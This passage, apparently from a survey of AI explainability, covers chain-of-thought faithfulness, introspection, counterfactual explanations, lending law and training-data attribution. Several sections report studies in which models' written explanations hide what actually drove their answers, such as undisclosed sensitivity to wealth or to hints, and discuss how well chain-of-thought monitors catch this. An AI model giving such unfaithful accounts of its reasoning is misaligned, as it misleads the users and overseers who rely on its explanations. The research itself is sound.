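Here $x_1, \dots, x_m$ are the altered versions, $Y$ is the model's answer, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures the difference between two sets of probabilities, which is zero if they are identical. For the nursing example, the swap gives $0.70\ln(0.70/0.26) + 0.30\ln(0.30/0.74) \approx 0.42$. The stated effect of a concept is the share of explanations that present it as an influence. For gender, this share was zero. A model's faithfulness score is the correlation between real and stated effects across the concepts in a question.

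Another question described a rich man and a low-income man helping with a bake sale. The low-income man asked for help with the measurements, and the rich man double-checked the oven. The question was which of them is generally incompetent.

| Concept | GPT-3.5: effect | GPT-3.5: cited | GPT-4o: effect | GPT-4o: cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What each man was doing | 0.37 | 100% | 0.03 | 100% |
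| The event they signed up for | 0.04 | 2% | 0.03 | 0% |
| Their wealth | 0.28 | 2% | 0.64 | 0% |

Both models almost always declined to choose and gave the question's ambiguity as the reason. But when the researchers removed any mention of the men's wealth, both often chose the man who had asked for help, although the question was no clearer. Matton and colleagues suspect that safety training makes the models refuse when a question mentions social identity, and that the explanations hide this.

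On 30 such questions about social bias, GPT-3.5 scored 0.75, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.62 and GPT-4o 0.56. On 30 medical questions, they scored 0.50, 0.30 and 0.34 respectively. With so few questions, the uncertainty is large (0.24 to 0.86 for GPT-4o on the first set), so the ranking may not hold, and all three models are now old. A model can also score high despite a serious omission. GPT-3.5 got 0.72 on the bake-sale question because it cited the most influential concept, even though it almost never mentioned the men's wealth.

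### When the model needs the written steps

In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez and colleagues (2025) warn against treating chains of thought as explanations, a practice they found in 16 of 42 papers on medical AI and 17 of 27 on autonomous systems. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) replies that leaving out a hint doesn't prove a chain of thought unfaithful, because a model's computation may not translate cleanly into a step-by-step account. It is fair to object that an omission doesn't make the rest of the chain false. But if a loan applicant's postcode influenced a model's decision to refuse her and the chain of thought leaves that out, she would still get the wrong idea of why she was refused.

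Whether an influence appears in a model's written reasoning may depend on how much work it takes to use. An easy clue, such as a professor's opinion, requires no intermediate steps. *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested harder clues on two Claude models and one Qwen model. METR took mathematical problems that a model had failed in all of ten attempts and added a clue to the answer, so a correct answer almost certainly came from the clue. One clue gave the answer as the number of characters in a Latin phrase plus 4,002.

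METR examined 21,272 runs with clues that the models could use only by writing out their reasoning. It found just three in which the chain of thought plausibly neither showed the main steps nor mentioned the clue. This standard is looser than the one in the hint tests, since a chain that carries out the full calculation would pass even if it attributed the numbers to a dream. Under a stricter standard that required acknowledging the clue, the models were not reliably faithful even on complex clues.

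METR also had OpenAI's o3 read the problems and chains of thought, without seeing the clues, and decide whether a model had used one. It recognised 99.3% of the runs with clues and wrongly flagged 3.8% of those without. These rates are good for an investigation but less good for routine monitoring, because if one run in a thousand used a clue, there would be about 38 false alarms for every real case.

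The prompts in this experiment pushed the models to use the clues, which may have made them mention the clues more often. A replication by Arav Dhoot on 11 models supports the main pattern, since the models used hints unfaithfully mostly when the hints were simple. If the pattern extends to lending, a chain of thought would probably show a long calculation of the applicant's debts but could easily omit a bias about her postcode. Chains of thought may also reveal less as models improve, because a stronger model can do more without writing anything down.

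Chains of thought can also guide other models. Pal, Bau and Singh (2026), in *Do Explanations Generalize Across Large Reasoning Models?*, gave the same reasoning to five open models after removing any explicit statement of the answer. On 100 medical calculations, agreement between the models rose from 25% to 66%, partly because they made the same mistakes. Reasoning from GPT-OSS-20B raised the accuracy of OpenThinker-7B from 24% to 44%, while reasoning in the other direction lowered GPT-OSS-20B from 43% to 26%. However, a chain of thought could affect other models' answers even if it misrepresented how the first model reached its answer.

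### Training a model to describe itself

Developers can also train models to give more faithful explanations. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) added a line such as "Hint: B" to multiple-choice questions and recorded whether Qwen3-8B changed its answer when they removed the hint. They then trained a copy of Qwen3-8B to predict whether the answer would change and, if so, what the new answer would be. They also trained a copy to predict the results of activation patching, and trained a Llama model on both tasks for comparison.

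| Model predicting Qwen3-8B's behaviour | Removing the hint: exactly right | Activation patching: exactly right |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 8.9% | 5.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 58.1% | 54.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 83.4% | 64.0% |

Li and colleagues conclude that a model has privileged access to its own computation. Its advantage with the hints may have a simpler explanation, because a copy of Qwen can work out what Qwen would answer without the hint by answering the question itself. Being similar to the model also seems to matter more than being the same model. The slightly older Llama-3-8B described the internal features of Llama-3.1-8B just as well as Llama-3.1-8B did.

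The improvement over the untrained model is still large, and a model that can predict the effect of a hint gives the user useful information. But the training examples came from experiments on the model, so this approach extends other explanation methods rather than replacing them. Li and colleagues advise checking such explanations with more rigorous methods when the stakes are high.

### Introspection experiments

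Lindsey tested a model's reports on its internal states by changing those states with steering. The steering direction was the model's activations on a text that involves a concept minus its activations on a neutral text. In the prompt, Lindsey told the model that researchers might inject "thoughts" this way and asked whether it detected one.

Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected the injection and named the concept about 20% of the time at the best layer and strength. When the concept was text in capital letters, Claude reported an unexpected thought related to shouting. It reported the injection before writing anything about the concept, so it could not have inferred the injection from its own text. Lindsey could verify only the detection and the concept, and warns that Claude may have made up the other details in its reports.

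In another experiment, Lindsey inserted the out-of-place word "bread" as Claude's reply, and Claude described the word as an accident. When Lindsey also injected the concept of bread into Claude's activations before that reply, Claude accepted the word as intended. This suggests that Claude's answer depended partly on its earlier activations, not only on the visible text.

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the first experiment on two large open models with 821 concepts. Counting only coherent answers, Qwen3-235B reported an injection in up to 53.9% of trials at the best layer, but named the right concept in at most 13.9% at any layer. Of its 4,733 wrong guesses, 74.8% were "apple". Lederman and Mahowald infer that the models can detect that something is unusual without identifying it. Injecting a concept makes its name more likely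 to appear in the answer, which could explain many of the correct guesses.

Two things make the detection result less certain. In 30 trials without an injection, Qwen never reported one, but 30 trials can't rule out a false-alarm rate of several per cent. Injection also made Qwen more willing to agree with absurd claims. At one setting, 29% of the time it answered that it felt as though it had hands. It detected injections more often than that at the same setting, so Lederman and Mahowald still see some evidence of introspection.

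Training can make the detection of injected concepts much more reliable. In *Training Introspective Behavior*, Rivera (2025) raised a small model's accuracy from 0.4% to 85%. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, by Macar, Yang and colleagues, traces most of the ability that models have without this specific training to the stage that turns a model into an assistant. But a report that the concept "debt" is active would not establish that it caused a refusal. Lindsey also cautions that it is unclear how results with injected concepts apply to ordinary use.

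### Explaining another model's predictions

A language model can also turn another model's SHAP scores into a letter. Pan Li (2026), in *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful*, argues that a score shows how much a feature matters, but not for whom, under what conditions or in combination with what. Prose can include these details, for example that debt counts for more when income is low.

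However, a language model that receives only the scores can't determine whether this is true. As the earlier loan example showed, two models can have the same scores even though clearing the debt would help much more under one of them. Any statement in a letter about how much it would help is therefore a guess.

Pan Li lists fabricated content and unstable answers among the known problems of language models as explainers. A language model's general knowledge about lending is one likely source of invented reasons, and may explain Gemma's mismatch over the debt-to-income ratio in the loan study. In the same study, LightGBM treated a higher interest rate as a sign of repayment, and a language model explaining that result might well give a sensible-sounding reason that LightGBM never used. Software can check whether a letter gets the order and direction of the scores right, but it cannot use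 the scores to confirm the reasons the letter gives for them.

A letter can also describe the scores correctly but be wrong about borrowers in general. Pan Li simulated credit scores from a known formula, in which the share of available credit in use matters slightly more than missed payments (25 points against 24, on average). Several kinds of model learned to predict the scores with low error. For one neural network, SHAP gave missed payments 25.4 points and credit use 22.6. A letter that ranks missed payments first would describe that network correctly but get the formula's order wrong.

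Pan Li's method uses one language model to write explanations, a second to make predictions from them, and a third to revise the instructions when the predictions and explanations are inconsistent. It predicted better than the alternatives in three applications, including predicting which customers would cancel a service. Pan Li calls an explanation faithful if it matches the real relationships in the data. Such an explanation may help a lender understand borrowers, but it doesn't necessarily show why the lender's model refused a particular borrower.

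## Can an explanation say what would have changed the result, and does the law require it?

A refused borrower may care more about what would have got the loan approved than about why it was refused. The lender can check any answer by running the model on the changed application. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) gave the example of a lender that refuses someone who earns £30,000 but would have accepted the same person on £45,000. They defined a counterfactual explanation as a statement of which values led to a score and which other values would have led to a different one, with all remaining variables unchanged. Ideally, the alternative values differ as little as possible from the actual ones. They wanted such statements to help people understand a decision, contest it or get a better one next time, without learning how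 the model works.

### Finding the nearest change

Training keeps the data fixed and adjusts the weights. To find a counterfactual, software keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the input:

$$\arg\min_{x'}\max_{\lambda}\; \lambda\,\big(f(x')-y'\big)^2 + d(x,x'), \qquad d(x,x')=\sum_k \frac{|x_k-x'_k|}{\mathrm{MAD}_k}$$

Here $x$ is the applicant's record, $x'$ is the altered record and $y'$ is the desired output. The software gradually raises $\lambda$ until the output is close enough to $y'$. $\mathrm{MAD}_k$ is the median absolute deviation, a feature's typical distance from its median, so a given change counts for less if the feature varies a lot between borrowers. Adding up absolute differences also tends to leave most features unchanged, which keeps the explanation short. The search usually follows gradients, but this fails for boosted trees, whose output changes in steps and has a slope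 of zero almost everywhere. For these, the software has to try the trees' thresholds instead.

The applicant from the first example has a debt ratio of 0.5, two late payments and an average account age of six years, which gives log-odds of −1.5. Suppose the lender approves anyone with log-odds of at least 0, and the typical deviations are 0.15 for the debt ratio, one for the number of late payments and three years for the average account age.

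| Change | New log-odds | Distance in raw units | Distance in typical deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt ratio from 0.5 to 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 3.3 |
| Late payments from 2 to 0 | 0.1 | 2 | 2 |
| Account age from 6 to 21 years | 0 | 15 | 5 |

Clearing the debt is the nearest change in raw units, but only because the debt ratio runs from 0 to 1. Removing the late payments is nearest once the features are scaled.

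Wachter and colleagues had the same problem with a small network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade average and admission test score. They searched for changes that would give each student an average prediction. With unscaled squared distances, and with race limited to its two recorded values, the search produced a grade average of 8.4 for one student and −1.6 for another, both impossible. With the scaled distance above, the search changed the test scores and kept the grade averages the same.

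The counterfactuals for the two Black students among the five examples also changed their race to white, which showed that the network's predictions for them depended on race. Race may still have affected a prediction when a counterfactual leaves it unchanged, because each counterfactual describes only one way to change the result.

### Changes a borrower can make

An applicant can't go back and pay two old bills on time, so the nearest counterfactual is useless as advice. But if the late payments are a mistake in the file, it helps the applicant identify which entry to dispute.

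Recourse is a person's ability to change a model's decision through features that she can control. Ustun and colleagues, who studied recourse in linear models, search only among the actions $A(x)$ open to that person:

$$\min_{a\in A(x)} \mathrm{cost}(a) \quad \text{such that } f(x+a) \text{ is an approval}$$

If the applicant can change only her debts, she has to pay off all of them. If she had a third late payment, paying them all off would still leave her at −0.8, and she would have no recourse except to wait.

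Features also affect each other. If the applicant pays off her loans and closes those accounts, her average account age might fall from six years to two. Her log-odds are then $1 - 0 - 1.6 + 0.2 = -0.4$, and the lender refuses her again, although the table lists clearing the debt as sufficient. Waiting, however, could work much sooner than the table suggests. If the lender counts late payments only from the past three years, then after three years without a new one her log-odds are $1 - 1.5 - 0 + 0.9 = 0.4$, and she gets the loan.

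Wachter and colleagues left such causal links out on purpose. They argued that an accurate causal model is hard to build and harder to explain to a layperson, and that treating features as independent makes sense for someone checking a file for errors. That assumption seems right for disputing an entry, but not for deciding which debt to pay first.

Changing the prediction also need not change the outcome, as with the antibiotic doses in the readmission model. One of their counterfactuals gave the insulin level at which a diabetes model would have scored a woman's risk at 0.51, but a treatment that brought her to that level might not change her actual risk.

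### Pictures and text

On an image network, the same search tends to find a change that people can hardly see. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 brightness values. If the class score has a slope of size 0.01 for each value, shifting every value by 0.2% of its range in the right direction changes the score by about 3. This is called an adversarial perturbation, and Wachter and colleagues describe it as a counterfactual under another name. It correctly describes what would have changed the result, but a person can't use it. Wachter and colleagues suggest that these altered images lie slightly outside the set of real ones, and that a counterfactual has to be possible as well as close to the original.

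One remedy is to search only among images that a generative model can produce. Such a model, $G$, turns a short list of numbers $u$ into a picture, and the software adjusts $u$ instead of the pixels:

$$\min_u\; \lambda\,\big(f(G(u))-y'\big)^2 + d\big(x,G(u)\big)$$

The change is then more likely to be something people can see, such as a different beak on a bird. But the change depends on $G$ as well as on the classifier. If $G$ never learned to draw a hospital's stamp, the search can't show that an X-ray classifier relies on one.

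Even when an algorithm's change is visible, it may be smaller than the one a person would choose. *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* (Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar, 2025) cites two user studies by Delaney and colleagues, in which people who altered misclassified images made larger and more meaningful changes than algorithms did.

Text can't be changed in small steps, since a slightly shifted word vector usually doesn't correspond to any word. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual method as swapping keywords, such as "terrible" for "great" in a film review, and rerunning the model after each swap. But a swap can spoil the text: if software replaces "denied" with "granted" in an application that says "I denied having other debts", the model may react to the odd wording instead of the meaning. A second language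 model can rewrite the whole sentence fluently, but it may also change other details, making it unclear which change mattered.

### Asking a language model for its own counterfactual

People can also ask a language model what would have changed its answer. Unlike the self-explanations in the previous section, the reply is easy to test. Dehghanighobadi and colleagues asked seven open models to answer a question and then rewrite the input so that the answer would change to a given alternative. Each model then answered its own rewritten version in a new conversation. The table shows how often four of the models gave the intended answer.

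| Task | Llama, 8B | Llama, 70B | Gemma, 27B | DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions about people, such as loans | 33% | 90% | 84% | 84% |
| Income above $50,000 or not | 6% | 67% | 100% | 34% |
| Tone of financial tweets | 65% | 88% | 75% | 77% |
| Tone of film reviews | 42% | 94% | 99% | 92% |
| Relation between two sentences | 61% | 87% | 23% | 72% |
| School mathematics | 4% | 13% | 6% | 3% |

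The mathematics scores are not directly comparable with the others because a loan decision has only one alternative, while a rewritten mathematics problem has to produce one particular number. The models also had to answer without showing their working. In one case, a Llama model had to change a problem whose correct answer was 16 so that the answer became 25. The correct answer to its new problem was 22, and the model answered 26 when it solved that problem.

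When the researchers kept the earlier exchange in the chat instead of starting a new conversation, a Mistral model's rate on mathematics rose from 0% to 86%, probably because it could repeat the target it had just seen. A user who asks "would you approve me now?" in the same chat is running this weaker test.

A counterfactual can change a model's answer and still be uninformative. To measure how close counterfactuals came to the smallest change that would work, Mayne and colleagues used tasks with only two to four features. They had each model classify every possible combination, at most 1,936 per task, so they could look up the nearest case that got the other answer. When they simply asked for a counterfactual, those from OpenAI's o3 always changed the answer, but overshot the nearest sufficient change by an average of 16%, 42% and 50% of the full range on the three tasks. When asked to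 raise a house's predicted price above $1.5 million, o3 gave the largest house available, with 10,000 square feet and four floors, 46% of the time, which reveals almost nothing about where its prediction crosses that threshold.

When the researchers asked for the smallest sufficient change, the seven models mostly changed too little. On the income task, the average share of counterfactuals that worked fell from 97% to 36%. A borrower who followed such advice would often be refused again. Unstable answers don't seem to be the cause of the failures, at least for Llama 3.3 70B, because 91% of its failed counterfactuals also failed under all 50 rewordings of the question.

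Larger models may do better. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) compared ten Llama and Qwen models. Each doubling in size was associated with a 12-percentage-point increase in the share of rewrites that changed the model's answer. Mayne and colleagues found no clear relationship with general ability, but their smallest open model had 27 billion parameters, while the smallest in the Kalyvas study had about one billion. All three studies tested models from 2025 or earlier, so the rates may be out of date.

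Kalyvas and colleagues also tried a prompt that made the model name its main evidence before editing. The explanations became more plausible, because the edits were smaller and fell more often on passages that people had marked as evidence. But they also became less faithful, because the edits changed the answer less often.

### The duty to give reasons in the United States

Regulation B, which implements the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires lenders to give the specific, principal reasons for refusing credit. Citing internal standards or too low a score is not enough. Lenders usually list up to four reasons, such as card balances that are too high compared with the credit limits. The regulation does not require them to say what would have led to an approval.

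The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB, 2022) confirmed that this duty also applies to lenders that use complex algorithms. The law firm Cooley's *CFPB Warns Complex Consumer Credit Decision Models May Violate ECOA* (2022) explains that a lender may therefore break the law by using a model so complex that the lender cannot state why it refused someone. A second CFPB circular (2023) dealt with lenders that use AI and tick an inaccurate reason for a refusal on the bureau's sample form.

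The bureau withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, according to the CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance*. The withdrawal removed the bureau's explanation of how the rule applies to complex models, but it did not repeal the Act or the regulation, so lenders must still give applicants specific reasons.

### The duty to explain in the European Union

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that a machine makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects. Article 15(1)(h) entitles people subject to such decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved". In 2017, Wachter and colleagues argued that the GDPR gave people no legal right to have an individual decision explained, because it mentions explanation only in a non-binding recital.

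The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU, 2025) has since clarified what Article 15 requires, in case C-203/22. An Austrian customer could not get a phone contract at €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. According to the CJEU's press release, an Austrian court ruled in a final decision that the company had given her too little information. She then went to another court to have that decision enforced, and that court asked the CJEU what the company had to provide.

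The judgment requires the company to explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step is enough. Telling her to what extent different data would have led to a different result could be enough. That comes close to a counterfactual explanation, although the court did not prescribe a method.

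The scoring company can't avoid the duty merely because another firm signs the contracts. The law firm Arthur Cox explains that, under an earlier judgment, a credit score counts as a decision under Article 22 if the firm that receives it "draws strongly" on it. The scoring company doesn't have to publish its algorithm. If trade secrets are at issue, a court can examine them in private, according to Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. The European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in November 2025, but White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reported in summer 2026 that they were still under negotiation.

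Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the part an AI system played in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It covers certain high-risk systems, including those used for credit assessment, and applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide such a right. National Law Review and the Slovenian regulator AKOS report that an amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems of this kind from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Borrowers probably can't use Article 86 before then, because it depends on the high-risk classification. But the article is in a different chapter from the obligations on high-risk systems, so a lawyer might argue that the postponement doesn't cover it.

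### Reasons from each kind of model

With a logistic regression or an additive model, a lender can read the reasons from each feature's contribution, though their order depends on the baseline. Compared with someone who has no debts or late payments, the applicant loses 1.6 for her late payments and 1.5 for her debts. Compared with an average borrower, who has one late payment and a debt ratio of 0.2, she loses 0.8 and 0.9, so debt becomes the main reason. The smallest change that would reverse the decision, measured in typical deviations, is still to remove the late payments. A lender could send her a main reason and a counterfactual that are both correct but name different features.

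For boosted trees, lenders can take reasons from SHAP scores and find counterfactuals by search, though the scores have the ambiguity about absent features described earlier. The reasons and counterfactuals both refer to named columns, so an applicant can at least understand them.

A network that reads three years of raw transactions is harder to explain. Software can compute attributions and counterfactuals for it, but it doesn't help a borrower to hear that the result would have changed if 300 transactions had been slightly different. The lender has to group the transactions under headings such as missed payments, and the network may not group them that way.

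There is no settled method for finding what would have changed a decision written by a language model. The reasons the model gives may leave out what mattered, and attributions for its letter depend on how the lender measures a change in text. The lender can test a proposed counterfactual by running the original and altered applications many times. Suppose the model approves the original in 20% of runs and the version with a higher income in 60%. Whether the higher income "would have changed the result" then depends on a cutoff, and neither Regulation B nor the judgment in C-203/22 sets one.

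## Can an output be traced to the training data?

A counterfactual explanation changes the applicant's record and keeps the model fixed. Another kind of counterfactual changes the model's training data. Suppose a lender's model rejects an applicant but would have approved her if three past borrowers had been missing from that data. Those three borrowers are then part of the reason for the rejection. Training data attribution is the search for such examples, whereas input attribution scores the parts of the application.

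### Deleting one borrower from a regression

Linear regression predicts a quantity as a weighted sum of features, with the weights that minimise the squared errors. For this model, the effect of deleting one training example has an exact formula, which Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Most Influential Subset Selection*, take from the statistics of the 1970s:

$$\hat\theta_{-i} - \hat\theta = \frac{(X^\top X)^{-1}x_i\,r_i}{1-h_i}, \qquad h_i = x_i^\top (X^\top X)^{-1}x_i$$

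The left side is the change in the fitted weights when borrower $i$ is deleted. $X$ is the table of all borrowers' features, $x_i$ is borrower $i$'s row, and $r_i$ is the residual, here the prediction minus the actual value. The leverage $h_i$ lies between 0 and 1 and is high for borrowers whose features are far from everyone else's. The textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) points out that one fit is enough to calculate the result of every such deletion.

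Suppose a lender fits a straight line to the debts and losses, both in thousands, of five past borrowers, and the slope is 0.4. The last column of the table leaves out the division by $1-h_i$.

| Debt | Loss | Residual | Leverage | Change in slope if deleted | Without the division |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.38 | −0.077 | −0.048 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.28 | −0.011 | −0.008 |
| 3 | 3 | −0.4 | 0.22 | 0.010 | 0.008 |
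| 4 | 4 | −1.0 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.4 | 0.92 | 0.600 | 0.048 |

Deleting the fifth borrower raises the slope from 0.4 to 1, because the other four lie exactly on a line of slope 1. Someone looking for large residuals would miss this borrower, whose high leverage pulls the fitted line close and leaves a small residual.

The effect of deleting several borrowers together is not simply the sum of the effects of deleting each one alone. Hu and colleagues show that if the data contain $c$ identical copies of an example, each with leverage $h$, deleting all of them changes a prediction $c(1-h)/(1-ch)$ times as much as deleting one. For two copies with a leverage of 0.4 each, the ratio is 6. Deleting only one copy has little effect because the other remains in the data.

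### The influence function

Most models have no exact deletion formula, and retraining once for every example takes far too long. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted an approximation from statistics. At the end of training, the gradients of all the examples' losses with respect to the weights cancel out. Removing an example $z$ upsets this balance, so the weights move until the remaining gradients cancel again. The influence function estimates this movement and its effect on the loss for a test case:

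$$L(z_{\text{test}},\hat\theta_{-z}) - L(z_{\text{test}},\hat\theta) \approx \frac{1}{n}\,\nabla_\theta L(z_{\text{test}},\hat\theta)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta L(z,\hat\theta)$$

Here $n$ is the number of training examples and $H$ is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives of the average training loss, which describes how the loss curves. In a direction where the loss is nearly flat, the weights move a long way because moving them barely changes the average loss on the other examples. A positive result means removing $z$ would make the prediction worse.

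Hu and colleagues point out that, for linear regression, the estimated change in the weights is the exact formula without the division by $1-h_i$. In the example, the estimate therefore gives the first and fifth borrowers equally large effects on the slope, although the true effects differ by a factor of almost eight. With thousands of borrowers and a few features, most leverages are close to zero, so leaving out the division hardly matters except for outliers.

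The derivation assumes that the loss is smooth and strictly convex, so that it has a single lowest point, and that training has reached it. Logistic regression can meet these conditions. Koh and Liang retrained a logistic regression model, leaving out one image of a handwritten digit each time, and the resulting changes closely matched the estimates.

Deep networks usually break both assumptions. Their loss has flat directions and directions that curve downwards, and developers rarely train them all the way to a minimum. A common remedy, damping, adds a constant $\lambda$ to the curvature in every direction. Where the curvature is 0.001, adding $\lambda = 0.01$ reduces its inverse from 1,000 to about 91, so the estimates depend partly on the choice of $\lambda$. With damping, Koh and Liang found a correlation of 0.86 between estimated and actual changes for a network that had not converged.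 But the network had only 2,616 weights, and they measured the actual changes by continuing to train it without each example instead of starting again.

Koh and Liang also showed that training data attribution can find a fault that is hard to see in a model's weights. From a dataset of 20,000 diabetic patients, they removed 20 of the 24 children under ten, leaving four, three of whom had been readmitted to hospital. They then trained a logistic regression to predict readmission, and it misclassified many children in the test set. The weight for being a child didn't stand out, since 14 of the 127 features had larger ones. But for one misclassified child, the four children in the training data were 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patients.

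### What the estimates mean for deep networks

Later studies were less encouraging. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) cites several, starting with Basu and colleagues in 2020, that found influence functions fragile and numerically unstable in deep learning, and inaccurate on larger networks.

Part of the problem is what the estimates are supposed to match. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) cites *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae and colleagues, 2022) as finding that remedies such as damping move the estimate away from the effect of retraining without the example. A damped estimate is closer to the effect of starting from the finished network, removing the example from the training data and letting the weights adjust, with a penalty for moving far. This may be enough to learn whether the existing network depends on an example,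 but it doesn't establish how the network would have turned out if it had never been trained on it.

Retraining is not a perfect reference either, because two training runs on the same data produce different networks if the random starting weights or the order of the examples differ. Removing one example out of millions may easily change the network less than this randomness does, so a single retrained network can't reliably show what the example did.

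### Influence in language models

A single layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, and its Hessian has a trillion entries. In 2023, Grosse and colleagues used an approximation called EK-FAC to apply influence functions to language models with up to 52 billion parameters. EK-FAC treats each layer separately and replaces its Hessian with a product of two much smaller tables, one for the layer's inputs and one for the gradients at its outputs. In the example above, each table has a million entries. EK-FAC then corrects the estimated curvatures.

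The passages with the most influence on the smaller models mostly shared words with the output, while those for larger models more often shared a theme or an abstract structure with it. This was an important early result, but it came from reading the highest-ranked passages, which can look relevant without having caused the output.

Checking whether particular training examples caused an output requires retraining the model. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) describes a check that uses copies of GPT-2 trained on 100 random halves of a dataset. Researchers add up the influence scores of the examples in each half and compare the totals with the copies' actual losses. Hu and colleagues question this kind of test because it assumes that the effect of a group of examples is the sum of their individual effects. *From Reweighting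 to Rewriting* (2026) cites recent studies in which influence estimates for language models corresponded only weakly to the effects of filtering or reweighting data.

Sindlinger and colleagues tested whether influence functions find the training data that gives a model a specific ability. They trained GPT-2-type models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, and trained second models without the sentences that showed a particular grammatical pattern or stated a particular fact. They kept only the test cases that the full model got right and the filtered model got wrong. They ranked each training sentence by its influence on the right version of a test case, such as "The boy hurt himself", minus its influence on a wrong version, such as "The boy hurt herself".

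For the largest model trained on general text, up to 86% of the ten highest-ranked sentences contained the target pattern when it was the kind in "There are few cars", but at most 30% did when the pattern involved words like "himself". Many of the other highly ranked sentences were still related to the pattern. A sentence like "the boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn which pronoun goes with "boy". BM25, a conventional search method that ranks texts by the words they share with a query, found sentences with words like "himself" every time, but did worse than the best influence method on two of the four patterns and on facts.

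Facts were harder to trace. For a model trained on Wikipedia, at most 26% of the ten highest-ranked sentences mentioned both names in the fact being traced, such as Paris and France. With K-FAC, a simpler version of EK-FAC, 66% mentioned only one of them. Some of the highest-ranked sentences were fragments like "Buenos Aires, October 23." because the scoring method gave too much weight to very short texts.

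The retraining results suggest that this is not only a fault of the scores. The filtered model was trained without the sentences containing both names and, for rarer names, without those containing only one. Its accuracy on facts with enough support in Wikipedia still fell only from 20.5% to 17.3%. It lost 261 of the roughly 660 facts the full model knew, but got some right that the full model had missed, sometimes because a competing answer had disappeared from the data. The roughly 400 facts that both models got right may have survived because the filter missed some relevant sentences, or because the filtered model guessed the answers from other text. Either way, it would be wrong to assume that each fact a model knows comes from a few documents that state it. The experiment used one training run per setting, so some of the changes may be due to chance.

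### Evidence that gets averaged away

In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem of unknown sources by inventing the facts. They further trained Qwen3.5-4B, a four-billion-parameter model, on documents about made-up functions that always return the same value, so only those documents could have taught the model the answers.

When each fact had one document, a gradient-based method called TRAK found about 90% of the right documents. With 50 documents per fact, it found less than 10%. EK-FAC, another gradient-based method, fell from 70% to 45%. BM25, a keyword-search method, did well throughout because the invented function names were easy to match.

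Yu and colleagues traced many of the failures to two causes. A document's score averages over all its tokens, although only a few of them state the fact. The usual training loss also gives little weight to tokens the model already predicts well. If $p$ is the probability that the model gives a token, then

$$\nabla_\theta\big[-\log p\big] = (1-p)\,\nabla_\theta\left[-\log\frac{p}{1-p}\right]$$

For a token with $p = 0.99$, the factor $1-p$ shrinks the gradient to a hundredth of the one on the right. A model that has learned a fact gives the decisive token a high probability, so the documents it learned the fact from get low scores. Using the gradient on the right and counting only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document raised the share of correct documents found by 35 to 72 percentage points, depending on the method.

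These low scores may be correct. If 50 documents state a fact, deleting one of them probably changes almost nothing, so a method that estimates the effect of deleting one document should give each a low score. Yu and colleagues' benchmark instead rewards finding all the documents that taught the model the fact. Both goals are reasonable, but a developer investigating a false claim usually wants to find all its sources.

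The changed loss also did better in a retraining test on a separate set of facts. Yu and colleagues removed the highest-ranked documents, retrained the model and measured how far its factual accuracy fell. At the largest number of removals, the drop increased from 8% to 40% for TRAK, and from 30% to 46% for EK-FAC with both changes. This is better evidence of a causal connection than how the documents look, though the experiments covered only single-token answers.

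### Searching for the same words

OLMoTrace, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, searches the training text of the institute's open OLMo models for passages that match parts of an answer word for word. It shows the user the documents those passages come from, but doesn't estimate whether they caused the answer.

A match proves that the words were in the training data, which helps people check whether a model copied a passage or find where a claim may have appeared. It doesn't prove that the model needed that document, since it might have produced the same words after learning from others. Matching also misses documents that gave the model the same fact in different words. OLMoTrace makes no causal claim, so these are limits on how people can use its results rather than failures of the method.

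Influence functions and text matching both require access to the training data, which a lender that rents a language model usually doesn't have.

### What changed between two versions

A lender may also want to know why an updated model refuses people whom the old version approved. For the logistic regression described earlier, the lender can find out by subtracting the old weights from the new ones. Suppose an update changes only the weight for each late payment, from −0.8 to −1.2. The log-odds of the applicant with two late payments fall from −1.5 to −2.3, and the new weight explains the whole change.

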